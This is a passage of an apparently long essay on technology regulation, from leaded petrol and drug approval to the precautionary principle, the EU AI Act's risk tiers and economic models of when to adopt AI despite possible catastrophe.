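The Surgeon General's committee had about seven months to study leaded gasoline. It examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer use might reveal slower kinds of poisoning, and asked the government to keep studying the question. Congress did not pay for that work. For decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose laboratory the lead and car companies funded.

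Other ways of preventing engine knock already existed. Midgley and his colleagues had tested alcohol, and in 1921 he drove from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol. Drivers in Britain, France and Germany used alcohol blends between the wars, and Sun Oil sold an unleaded brand in the United States from 1927. Lead was cheaper and easier to handle in bulk because fuel needed only about one part in 1,300, whereas an alcohol blend needed a tenth or more. General Motors could also patent its use of lead, but not alcohol, which people had long burned in engines.

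Some substitutes for lead had risks too. Drivers also used benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene, which causes leukaemia. When American refiners finally removed lead, some replaced it with MTBE, which contaminated drinking water. These cases support Wildavsky's warning about bans, but alcohol was familiar, and neither benzene nor MTBE did damage on the scale of lead.

The later estimates of that damage are very large:

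- In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to lead, largely from petrol, had cost Americans alive in 2015 a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person on average. For the years before national blood tests began in the 1970s, they inferred exposure from petrol use, so those figures are the least certain.
- The average lead level in young American children's blood fell by about four-fifths between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, as lead disappeared from petrol and also from food cans.
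- The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency calculated in 1985 that cutting lead in petrol by about nine-tenths would cost refiners some $600 million a year and bring benefits several times as large, even if it ignored the effect on adults' blood pressure.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and Henderson described in advance how the harm would stay hidden, though nobody in 1925 could have predicted a loss of 2.6 IQ points. By the standard used for the ozone layer, the harm was foreseen and industry could have prevented it at moderate cost. From the 1970s the evidence was strong, and many countries tolerated a known harm by continuing to sell leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

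Trial and error worked in the factories, where deaths were sudden and unmistakable and the companies quickly learned to handle the lead additive more safely. It didn't protect children who breathed car exhaust, because the harm to each child was small and appeared years later, and doctors had hardly anyone unexposed to compare them with. The people harmed were also not the ones who could correct the error. Cars were just as useful without the additive, so the large benefits of driving don't justify the harm from lead.

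### Missed warnings and false alarms

Two cases cannot show how often societies ignore good warnings. The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013), which includes a chapter on lead in petrol by Herbert Needleman and David Gee. It describes some very long delays. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

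The editors mostly chose what the European Environment Agency calls false negatives, cases where somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared. An author who starts from a known disaster and searches backwards will usually find somebody who predicted it. The collection is good evidence about why governments fail to act, but it can't show what share of warnings turn out to be right.

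The editors acknowledged the gap and added a chapter on false positives, regulation that later proved unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, started from 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They accepted only four:

- the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
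- restrictions on irradiated food
- measures against a disease of maize

In most of the others, they concluded that the risk was real, that the evidence was still unsettled, or that nobody had actually regulated.

This count is a useful check on critics who treat every expensive rule as a mistake. But the 88 cases are examples taken from polemics, not a sample of warnings, so the count does not show that only one warning in 22 is false. It also includes only rules against risks that did not exist. A rule that costs $1 billion and removes a tiny but real risk is a mistake too, but it would not be among the four, and neither would a useful product that its inventor abandoned for fear of regulators.

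Medicine offers better evidence of what people lose when a new technology is delayed. American drug makers had been required since 1938 to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He estimated that the loss to patients, after allowing for money they no longer wasted on useless drugs, was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all their drug spending.

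The direction of Peltzman's finding is more secure than its size. He estimated what would have happened without the law by projecting the pattern of the 1950s, which were unusually productive years. If discoveries were about to slow anyway, his estimate is too high. New drugs became scarcer in Britain too, though by less. He also inferred the value of drugs from what doctors prescribed and patients bought, but a law requiring proof of effectiveness makes sense only if they often could not tell which drugs worked.

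Individual drugs show how hard it is to count the victims of delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in 1978 that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By then its maker had stopped general sales because it damaged patients' eyes and abdomens. Other drugs of the same type do save many lives after heart attacks, so the delay did hurt American patients, but rushing to approve practolol would have harmed patients too. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but few of them were American because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of its safety.

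Kelsey became a national hero, while patients who die because a good drug is late usually have no idea that it exists. Regulators therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. With steamboats and petrol, the pressure was to allow the technology, since the people who gained from it were organised and the victims were not. Neither Peltzman's result nor the *Late lessons* cases represent all technologies. Because drugs need permission before sale, mistakes in regulating them tend to be delays. Most other products can be sold without it, so regulators are more likely to miss warnings of harm.

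### What hindsight hides

Advocates of trial and error can reasonably reply to the steamboat and petrol cases that people who know how a story ended overestimate how easily others could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not told how the events ended, and most did not notice that knowing it had influenced them.

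Hindsight can mislead historians too. Burke wrote that, with hindsight, the boiler explosions after 1816 were almost inevitable, because builders ignored the design rules of Oliver Evans, who had developed the high-pressure engine in America. But Bernhardt points out that Evans also recommended ways of running the engine that produced sudden and dangerous pressures. A boat builder in 1816 who turned to Evans for guidance would have found both advice that reduced the risk of an explosion and advice that increased it.

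A list of disasters can make scientists' warnings look more reliable than they were, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that inventors introduce 1,000 technologies, and 20 of them do serious harm. Scientists warn about 18 of the 20, but also about 196 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that scientists had warned about 90 per cent of them. But the chance that a technology scientists warned about would do serious harm was only 18 in 214, or about 8 per cent. A government that banned every technology scientists warned about would stop 18 harmful ones but lose 196 harmless ones, some of which might be as valuable as electricity.

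This is a strong argument against banning a technology at the first warning, but there are cheaper ways to respond, such as commissioning an independent study. If each study cost $5 million, studying all 214 would cost about $1 billion, less than the yearly net benefit that the Environmental Protection Agency expected from cutting lead in petrol. A study in 1928 would not have found the damage from chlorofluorocarbons, but one might well have found the damage from lead long before the 1970s. The committee that let sales of leaded petrol resume in 1926 had asked for such a study.

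## What does the precautionary principle require of a technology with many uses?

In 1926 the Surgeon General's committee had a credible warning about leaded petrol but no proof of harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for that situation. Under all of them, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm, but some require a cheap precaution and others a ban. Most were written with a particular chemical, discharge or building project in mind. Electricity has thousands of uses, some of which prevent harm, so it is much harder to say what would count as precaution.

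### From German clean air law to Brussels

The precautionary principle entered West German law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for taking care in advance. The federal clean air law of 1974 required operators of industrial plants to limit their emissions as far as current technology allowed, even if nobody had shown that a particular plant was doing damage.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology could harm people not yet born, and that people's power to act had exceeded their ability to predict the consequences. He concluded that where humanity's survival might be at stake, people should give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to hopeful ones, because nobody has the right to risk everyone's future for a chance of improving it.

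In 1982 the United Nations adopted a very strict version of the precautionary principle in its World Charter for Nature, under which an activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand its possible ill effects. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit agreed on a milder version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under that principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

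In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American environmental organisation, brought together scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The resulting *Wingspread Statement* dropped Rio's conditions, so it covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and does not require precautions to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and extends the approach to "all human endeavors".

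The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) returned to a version closer to Rio's, though it covered human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. It said that measures must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with earlier ones. Officials should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review their decisions as evidence arrived. A producer might have to prove that a product was safe, but only case by case. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, the EU cannot extend that demand to all products. Consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

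### Weak and strong forms

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sorts these texts by how much they demand. Under a weak form, such as Rio's, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Sunstein considers this a truism but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Under a strong form, such as Wingspread's, the proponent of an activity must show that it is safe.

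International courts have been reluctant to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the International Court of Justice, in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river Uruguay, accepted that precaution might be relevant but denied that it had this effect. Governments have sometimes agreed to reverse the burden by treaty. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not be hazardous. States could at least study that question, because it concerned one activity in one ocean.

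There are other forms between these two. Sunstein quotes the lawyer Richard Stewart's list of four versions, which the table applies to the companies that hung high-voltage lighting wires over New York in the 1880s.

| Version | What it requires | What it would have meant in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | The city may order wires underground before experts agree on the danger |
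| Margin of safety | Limits below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A cap on voltage, below the lowest level known to kill |
| Best available technology | The best available safeguards, unless proponents show there is no appreciable risk | Buried and well-insulated cables for every company |
| Prohibitory | A ban, unless proponents show there is no appreciable risk | No high-voltage current until the companies prove it safe |

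### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against possible harm counts against all of them. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and banning genetically modified crops may keep cheaper or healthier food from people who need it. One of his examples is a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and just over a hundred lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close small water companies, leaving their customers to dig wells that contained even more arsenic.

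Applied to electricity in New York at the end of 1889, the Wingspread rule would have forbidden every outcome available to the city. High-voltage wires had killed people in the street, and the companies couldn't have proved them safe, so the rule would have stopped their use. New Yorkers would have gone back to gas lamps, which were more dangerous and which the gas companies couldn't have proved safe either. Homes beyond the short reach of Edison's low-voltage current would have gone without electric light and, later, without the electric pumps that saved infants' lives.

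Requiring only electricity to prove itself safe because gas was there first, as a defender might propose, would keep the precautionary principle from blocking both, but only by leaving the dangers of gas out of the comparison. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they mind losses more than they value equal gains, and because they judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind. Thousands of New Yorkers saw John Feeks's body hanging in the wires, while people suffocated by leaking gas lamps died in bed with no crowd watching.

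### Guarding against the worst case

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, restricted the principle in 2006 to cases where it can give guidance. He borrowed his conditions from John Rawls, who had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls thought they would use maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcomes of the options and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually a poor rule, since somebody who followed it strictly might never cross a road. Gardiner thinks it is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

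- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes
- people who choose the cautious option give up little that they care about
- the other options could end in a result that nobody could accept

He also counts only realistic outcomes, so an imagined disaster with no mechanism behind it doesn't trigger the rule. The philosopher Hopster and others discuss this restriction as a requirement of plausibility.

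In New York the first condition partly held, because nobody had reliable rates of electrical accidents. The other two failed, because giving up high-voltage current meant giving up most of what electricity later did, and the accidents, though horrible, threatened individuals and not the city's survival. Gardiner's principle therefore does not apply to electricity, so the city would have had to weigh gains against harms in the ordinary way. Limiting the principle in this way avoids Sunstein's objection, because it then applies only where the cautious option is itself acceptable.

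The principle leads to a different conclusion about one way of making electricity, burning coal. Gardiner treats climate change as the model case for his principle, and coal-fired power stations are a large source of the gases that cause it. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that even climate policy meets the conditions. Rawls could stipulate one chooser and two well-defined options, but a government that wants to replace fossil fuels has to act without knowing in detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like, or whether other countries will follow. Its voters may replace it with a government that does nothing. If the precaution is costly and risky too, the second condition fails and the government has to compare risks after all. I think Steigleder and colleagues are right that this makes the choice harder,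 but uncertainty about how to replace coal is a poor reason to build more coal plants.

### Making the precaution fit the harm

Daniel Steel's 2015 book tests each version of the principle instead of narrowing it as Gardiner does. Neil Manson's review, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the method. Each version specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. If the technology could do that harm, and the evidence reaches that level, decision-makers should take that precaution. Steel also requires each version to be proportionate, which means it must be consistent, so that it doesn't also recommend against its own precaution, and efficient, so that it favours cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

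Suppose New York had adopted a version of the principle that bans any technology shown to have killed members of the public. Banning high-voltage current would have brought back gas, which had also killed members of the public, so this version fails on consistency because it would have recommended against the result of its own ban. A version that requires burying and insulating the wires passes. Edison warned that buried cables would kill people in manholes, but better insulation would address that danger without putting the wires back overhead. Limiting every company to low voltage might also have passed, but at a far higher cost. Under Steel's approach, New York should therefore have allowed high-voltage current and put the wires underground, which is roughly what it did.

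Manson objects that Steel leaves the key terms of the precautionary principle vague. Steel calls climate change potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people, but denies that a carbon tax costing 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050 would be an economic catastrophe. Manson sees no general test behind the two judgements. He also thinks Steel counts possible harms two or three times, because scientists are already cautious when they report on the harms and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the report. Vague terms are a bigger problem for a technology with many uses, since regulators must define them again for each use.

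### The Collingridge dilemma and the rival principles

Applying the precautionary principle also requires knowing what the harm might be, which is hard because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that governments can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, companies have invested in it and other technologies depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. In one of his cases, leaded petrol, carmakers had designed engines around the fuel, so removing the lead meant changing engines as well as refineries.

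Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and the technology is hard to control later. Both problems are worse for a general-purpose technology. Nobody in 1889 could have listed the uses of electricity, because its customers had yet to invent most of them. Forty years later, factories had rebuilt their floors around motors, and no legislature could have withdrawn electricity. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and more on choices that are easy to correct. Economists have a related idea, option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

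Critics of precaution have proposed rules that favor innovation. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, published the proactionary principle in 2004. It protects people's freedom to innovate, puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and requires them to count the losses the restrictions would cause. In 2013 the heads of twelve companies, including chemical manufacturers, proposed a milder rule, the innovation principle, which asked EU leaders to consider the effect on innovation whenever they planned precautionary laws. Environmental groups saw this as an attempt to weaken the rules on chemicals.

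In New York, More's proactionary principle would have blocked the 300-volt limit, but it might also have blocked the 1884 law on burying wires, which came before the famous deaths. The innovation principle would have required lawmakers to count the large cost of the voltage limit but left them free to order burial. The proactionary principle has a serious weakness when harm is slow to appear. Opponents of leaded petrol, for example, could not have met its burden of proof in 1925.

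### One use at a time

Assigning the burden of proof requires a definite claim to prove. Westinghouse's alternating current lit shops, and in 1890 New York State used it for the first execution by electric chair. No single demonstration could have shown whether electricity was safe. Regulators can sensibly ask whether overhead wires, household wiring or coal-fired power stations are safe, and the answers differ.

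The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes this approach to artificial intelligence, with duties that depend mainly on what a system is for. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes four tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Inferring employees' emotions at work | A ban, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes |
| High risk | Tools for hiring, policing or helping judges interpret the law | Risk management, human oversight, documentation and an assessment before sale |
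| Transparency | Chatbots that deal with the public | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing compulsory |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, because they don't regard the transparency duties as a separate level of risk. They defend the design as a two-step balance. Lawmakers first weigh the harm a system might do to health, safety or fundamental rights against its purpose, which is why software that reads emotions is illegal for monitoring staff but allowed for medical reasons, subject to high-risk duties. They then weigh the reduction in risk against the burden on companies and regulators. This is much closer to the Commission's 2000 communication than to Wingspread. The maker of a hiring tool has to show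 that its risks are under control, while the maker of a spam filter doesn't have to prove anything.

Much depends on who decides which uses count as high-risk. A company whose product falls in a high-risk area can exempt it by judging that it poses no significant risk, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", or choosing a measure of risk that gives a convenient answer. Suppose a hiring tool has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each applicant. That sounds negligible, but if the tool screens 200,000 applications a year, it wrongly rejects about 200 people. The Commission has not prescribed a method for choosing between these measures. *Bounding the Black Box* also cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the categories as inflexible and points out that providers largely certify themselves.

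### Harms that do not depend on the use

Sorting by use works less well for a model that people can put to almost any use. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the Council and the Parliament proposed adding them. The Act classifies the most capable of these models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is among them. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk however customers use the models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) welcomes these rules as real progress.

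The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can miss a dangerous model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a biological model like ESM3, which designs proteins, could make it easier to develop biological weapons. The Act's duty to reduce that danger, for example by restricting access, applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. ESM3 does not seem to qualify under the current text and the Commission's guidelines, because the rules require breadth and its danger lies in one field.

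Other critics think the method fails for the most advanced models. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that multiplying probability by impact is useless when nobody can list the possible harms. Druzin and colleagues criticise the Act for not directly addressing human extinction, although it does require that people be able to stop high-risk systems. They favour a strong form of the principle, under which developers could not put an AI product on the market until they fully understood its potential harms, including any threat to humanity's existence.

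No general-purpose model could meet that standard, because customers find new uses after release. Sunstein's objection applies too, since keeping AI off the market would deprive people of any benefits it could bring to medicine and safety. Druzin and colleagues have a better argument, based on a principle from Sunstein's later work, *Laws of Fear* (2005). When a risk could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety, provided that regulators choose the least costly way to achieve it.

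Gardiner's conditions lead to a similar conclusion. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and nobody could accept the outcome. Gardiner also requires that the cautious option give up little, which depends on the precaution. Stopping AI development would give up a great deal, while testing the most capable models before release would give up much less. That is a good case for testing if it would prevent the catastrophe. If it wouldn't, governments would have to weigh the large, certain loss from stopping development against an unknown chance of a far larger one.

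*The Precautionary Principle (with application to the genetic modification of organisms)* limits the principle to harms that could spread through a whole system and ruin it. By that test, an electrocution is a local harm, while a virus designed with an AI model's help could be a systemic one. A regulator could therefore judge most uses of AI one at a time and apply stricter precautions to the few capabilities that could cause systemic harm.

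The European Commission can add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list only after finding that it is at least as risky as the uses already there, and the evidence will often come from people the use has already harmed. Governments can wait for such evidence about a bad hiring tool, because employers can stop using it. They have much less room to wait with a model that helps people make a virus, because they cannot recall the model once copies have spread.

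## When does it pay a society to wait?

Economists have studied hard-to-reverse choices for half a century, and several have recently modelled whether societies should hurry or delay a technology such as AI. Their conclusions range from launching at once to spreading adoption over nearly sixty years. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions, chiefly about how people find out about harm, whether they can reverse adoption, and whose losses count.

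### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that comparing expected benefits with expected costs favours development too much if people may later learn more about what the untouched land is worth. The comparison leaves out option value, the value of keeping the choice open, which matters even to someone who cares only about the average result.

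Suppose a country can adopt a technology this year or next, and only these two years matter. The technology brings in £10 billion a year if it is harmless and loses £20 billion a year if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 30 per cent, so a year of use is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = £1 billion. Adopting now is worth £2 billion over the two years and adopting next year is worth £1 billion, so adopting now appears better.

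Now suppose a study will show by next year whether the technology is harmful. A country that waits earns nothing this year and adopts next year only if the study finds no harm, so waiting is worth 0.7 × £10 billion, or £7 billion. Without the study, waiting was worth £1 billion, so the option value is £6 billion, and waiting is now worth much more than adopting.

The case for waiting depends on the country being unable to drop the technology. If it could do so as soon as the study found harm, it would do best to adopt now, earning £1 billion on average this year and £7 billion next year. If there is a chance η that it will be stuck with a harmful technology, adopting now is worth 8 − 6η billion pounds, so waiting is better only when η is above one-sixth.

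### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that every sector can adopt and that improves faster than the old one. They had generative AI in mind. The technology may or may not have a disaster in store, meaning that many of its uses turn out to be harmful. Sectors can drop it freely until the disaster strikes, but some of them cannot do so afterwards. The model uses these quantities:

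- Q_O and Q_N are a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector
- μ is the probability, on the evidence so far, that a disaster is coming
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes, if it is coming at all
- δ is the yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of Q_N
- η is the probability that a sector cannot go back to the old technology
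- ρ is the discount rate, which must be higher than g_N

Each year without a disaster is good news, because a harmful technology might have shown itself by then. If the starting probability is μ₀, then after t years it is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

A society that doesn't mind risk should use the new technology in a sector when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

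The left side is the extra output from using the technology now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the present value of a stuck sector's permanent losses, which are the old technology's output plus the new technology's damage in excess of its own output.

This example uses the invented values Q_O = 1, Q_N = 1.2, α = 1, δ = 2, λ = 0.1, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.05, g_O = 0.02, g_N = 0.03 and μ₀ = 0.3. At the start, the gain is 0.2. The bracket is 1/0.03 + 1.2/0.02, or about 93.3, and μλη is 0.015, so the expected loss is 1.4, seven times the gain. The table shows the gain and the expected loss over time, as multiples of the old technology's output in that year. It also shows the results if the new technology grows at 4 per cent.

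| Years waited | Chance a disaster is coming | Gain, 3% growth | Expected loss, 3% growth | Gain, 4% growth | Expected loss, 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| 15 | 9% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

At 3 per cent growth, the gain overtakes the expected loss after 16.1 years, when the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 8 per cent. At 4 per cent, it takes about 17.5 years. Surprisingly, a better technology therefore calls for a longer wait.

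Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to wait longer when a new technology grows faster. First, damage grows with the technology's capability, so a sector stuck with a faster-growing technology loses more. With a discount rate ρ of 5 per cent, raising the technology's growth rate g_N from 3 to 4 per cent doubles the factor 1/(ρ − g_N) from 50 to 100. Second, delay loses a smaller share of the technology's value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. One year's output is 2 per cent of the present value of the whole stream at 3 per cent growth, but only 1 per cent at 4 per cent growth. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead, which is a reason to adopt it sooner, but in the model this can outweigh the other two effects only in the early years.

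The result depends on damage rising in proportion to output. If damage instead stayed at its first-day level of 2.4 times the old technology's output, the wait would be about ten years at 3 per cent growth and under six years at 4 per cent. Proportional damage is plausible for disinformation, which does more harm when a better AI writes it. It is less plausible for electrocution, since a fallen wire does not become deadlier when the factories it supplies become more productive.

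Using illustrative values that include a 20 per cent chance of disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Companies would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, a firm that expected to bear half of it would adopt after about seven years, nine years earlier than is best for society. A tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the firm does not bear, would correct this. The tax would start at 75 per cent of the new technology's output and fall to about 20 per cent by the sixteenth year. But the right tax differs by sector, and a government may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman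 suggest a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until a set date and lets other sectors choose when to adopt it.

The belief rule is also risky when harm is slow to appear. A regulator who applied it to leaded petrol in 1926 would have grown more confident every year for decades that it was safe, because no sudden disaster occurred.

### When only use reveals the harm

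Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting, in which society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) considers the opposite case, learning by doing, in which people find out about harms only by using the technology. He assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

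Suppose that adopting the technology in a fraction x of the economy in the earlier example this year gives a chance x of discovering the harm, if there is any. The table gives the best plan and its average value over the two years.

| How the country learns | If it can drop a harmful technology | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| It never learns | Adopt everywhere, £2 billion | Adopt everywhere, £2 billion |
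| By waiting | Adopt everywhere, £8 billion | Wait a year, £7 billion |
| By doing | Adopt everywhere, £8 billion | Adopt in 58% of the economy, £3 billion |

When the country learns by doing and cannot go back, the average value of adopting in a fraction x of the country is 1 + x + 6x(1 − x) billion pounds. The country learns nothing if it adopts nowhere, and if it adopts everywhere, it learns too late to use what it has learned. The average value is highest when it adopts in 58 per cent of the country, which is less than would be best if it could learn nothing but much more than would be best if it could learn by waiting.

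Gans also finds that a pessimist may have reason to start using a technology, because use brings information. At a 35 per cent chance of harm, a year of use would lose £0.5 billion on average, and a country that could never learn should refuse the technology. A country that learned from use should adopt it in about 46 per cent of the economy, for an average gain of £1 billion, even if it could not reverse the decision. If it could, full adoption would be worthwhile up to a 50 per cent chance of harm, compared with one-third without learning. This supports Wildavsky's case for trial and error, but the case is much stronger when people can undo their errors.

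The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well for drugs and building materials, whose effects are much the same in a test as in use, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A trial with a few students could hardly have shown how Facebook affected a college where everybody had joined.

A single country can also learn by waiting while others adopt a technology first. American regulators learned the dangers of thalidomide and practolol largely from patients abroad. The world as a whole cannot learn this way, because if every country waits, there is no experience to learn from.

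### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about most technologies in both ways, and some harms, such as those from lead in petrol, appear only after many years of wide use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. Each year, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares more than society does about large gains or less about large losses, so it takes more risk than society would want.

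Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the best average result in the worst case, meaning the least favourable combination of what the company knows and what it wants. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap to follow the path it would choose if it controlled the scale-up itself, using only what it knows.

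A regulator might allow a technology a million users this year and ten million next year if no serious accident happens. A company that privately discovers a fault at 300,000 users may stop there. Because the company gives less weight to harm to others than society does, society would also want it to stop in that case. A company that finds no fault grows to the cap, which the regulator had already judged acceptable. On average, society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself.

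Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, no other policy with this guarantee is time-consistent. Under any other such policy, the regulator could later have a reason to change the rules, and the company could act in advance to influence the change.

The drawback of this guarantee is that even a company with good evidence that its product is safe must obey the cap, so a regulator that distrusts everything it hears may hold back a useful technology. The model also assumes that regulators can enforce the cap, and they need their own estimates of the danger to choose it. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal.

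### Risking extinction for growth

The disasters considered so far are ones that society survives. In a 2024 article, *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asked how long people should use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everybody in any given year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. When γ is 2, it is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

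Let g be the yearly growth from the technology, m the yearly chance of extinction and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use adds g to consumption for ever but puts all later life at risk, so it is worthwhile as long as

g > m × v

As people become richer, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, v, rises because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. Suppose the technology raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and v is now 6. People should then stop using the technology when v reaches 10.

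| γ | Consumption when people should stop, compared with today | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2.4% |

The technology is the same in all three rows, but raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to less than one in twenty. When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much consumption alone can improve life. With γ = 2 and the values above, life with unlimited consumption would be only one-sixth better than life today, so no amount of growth could justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven. With γ = 1 there is no such limit, and a large enough gain could justify almost any risk.

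Longer life does not lose its value in the same way. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

### Counting the deaths that delay causes

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument directly on longer life. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an AI far more capable than people might prevent most of those deaths. He compares AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He counts only people now alive and assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live.

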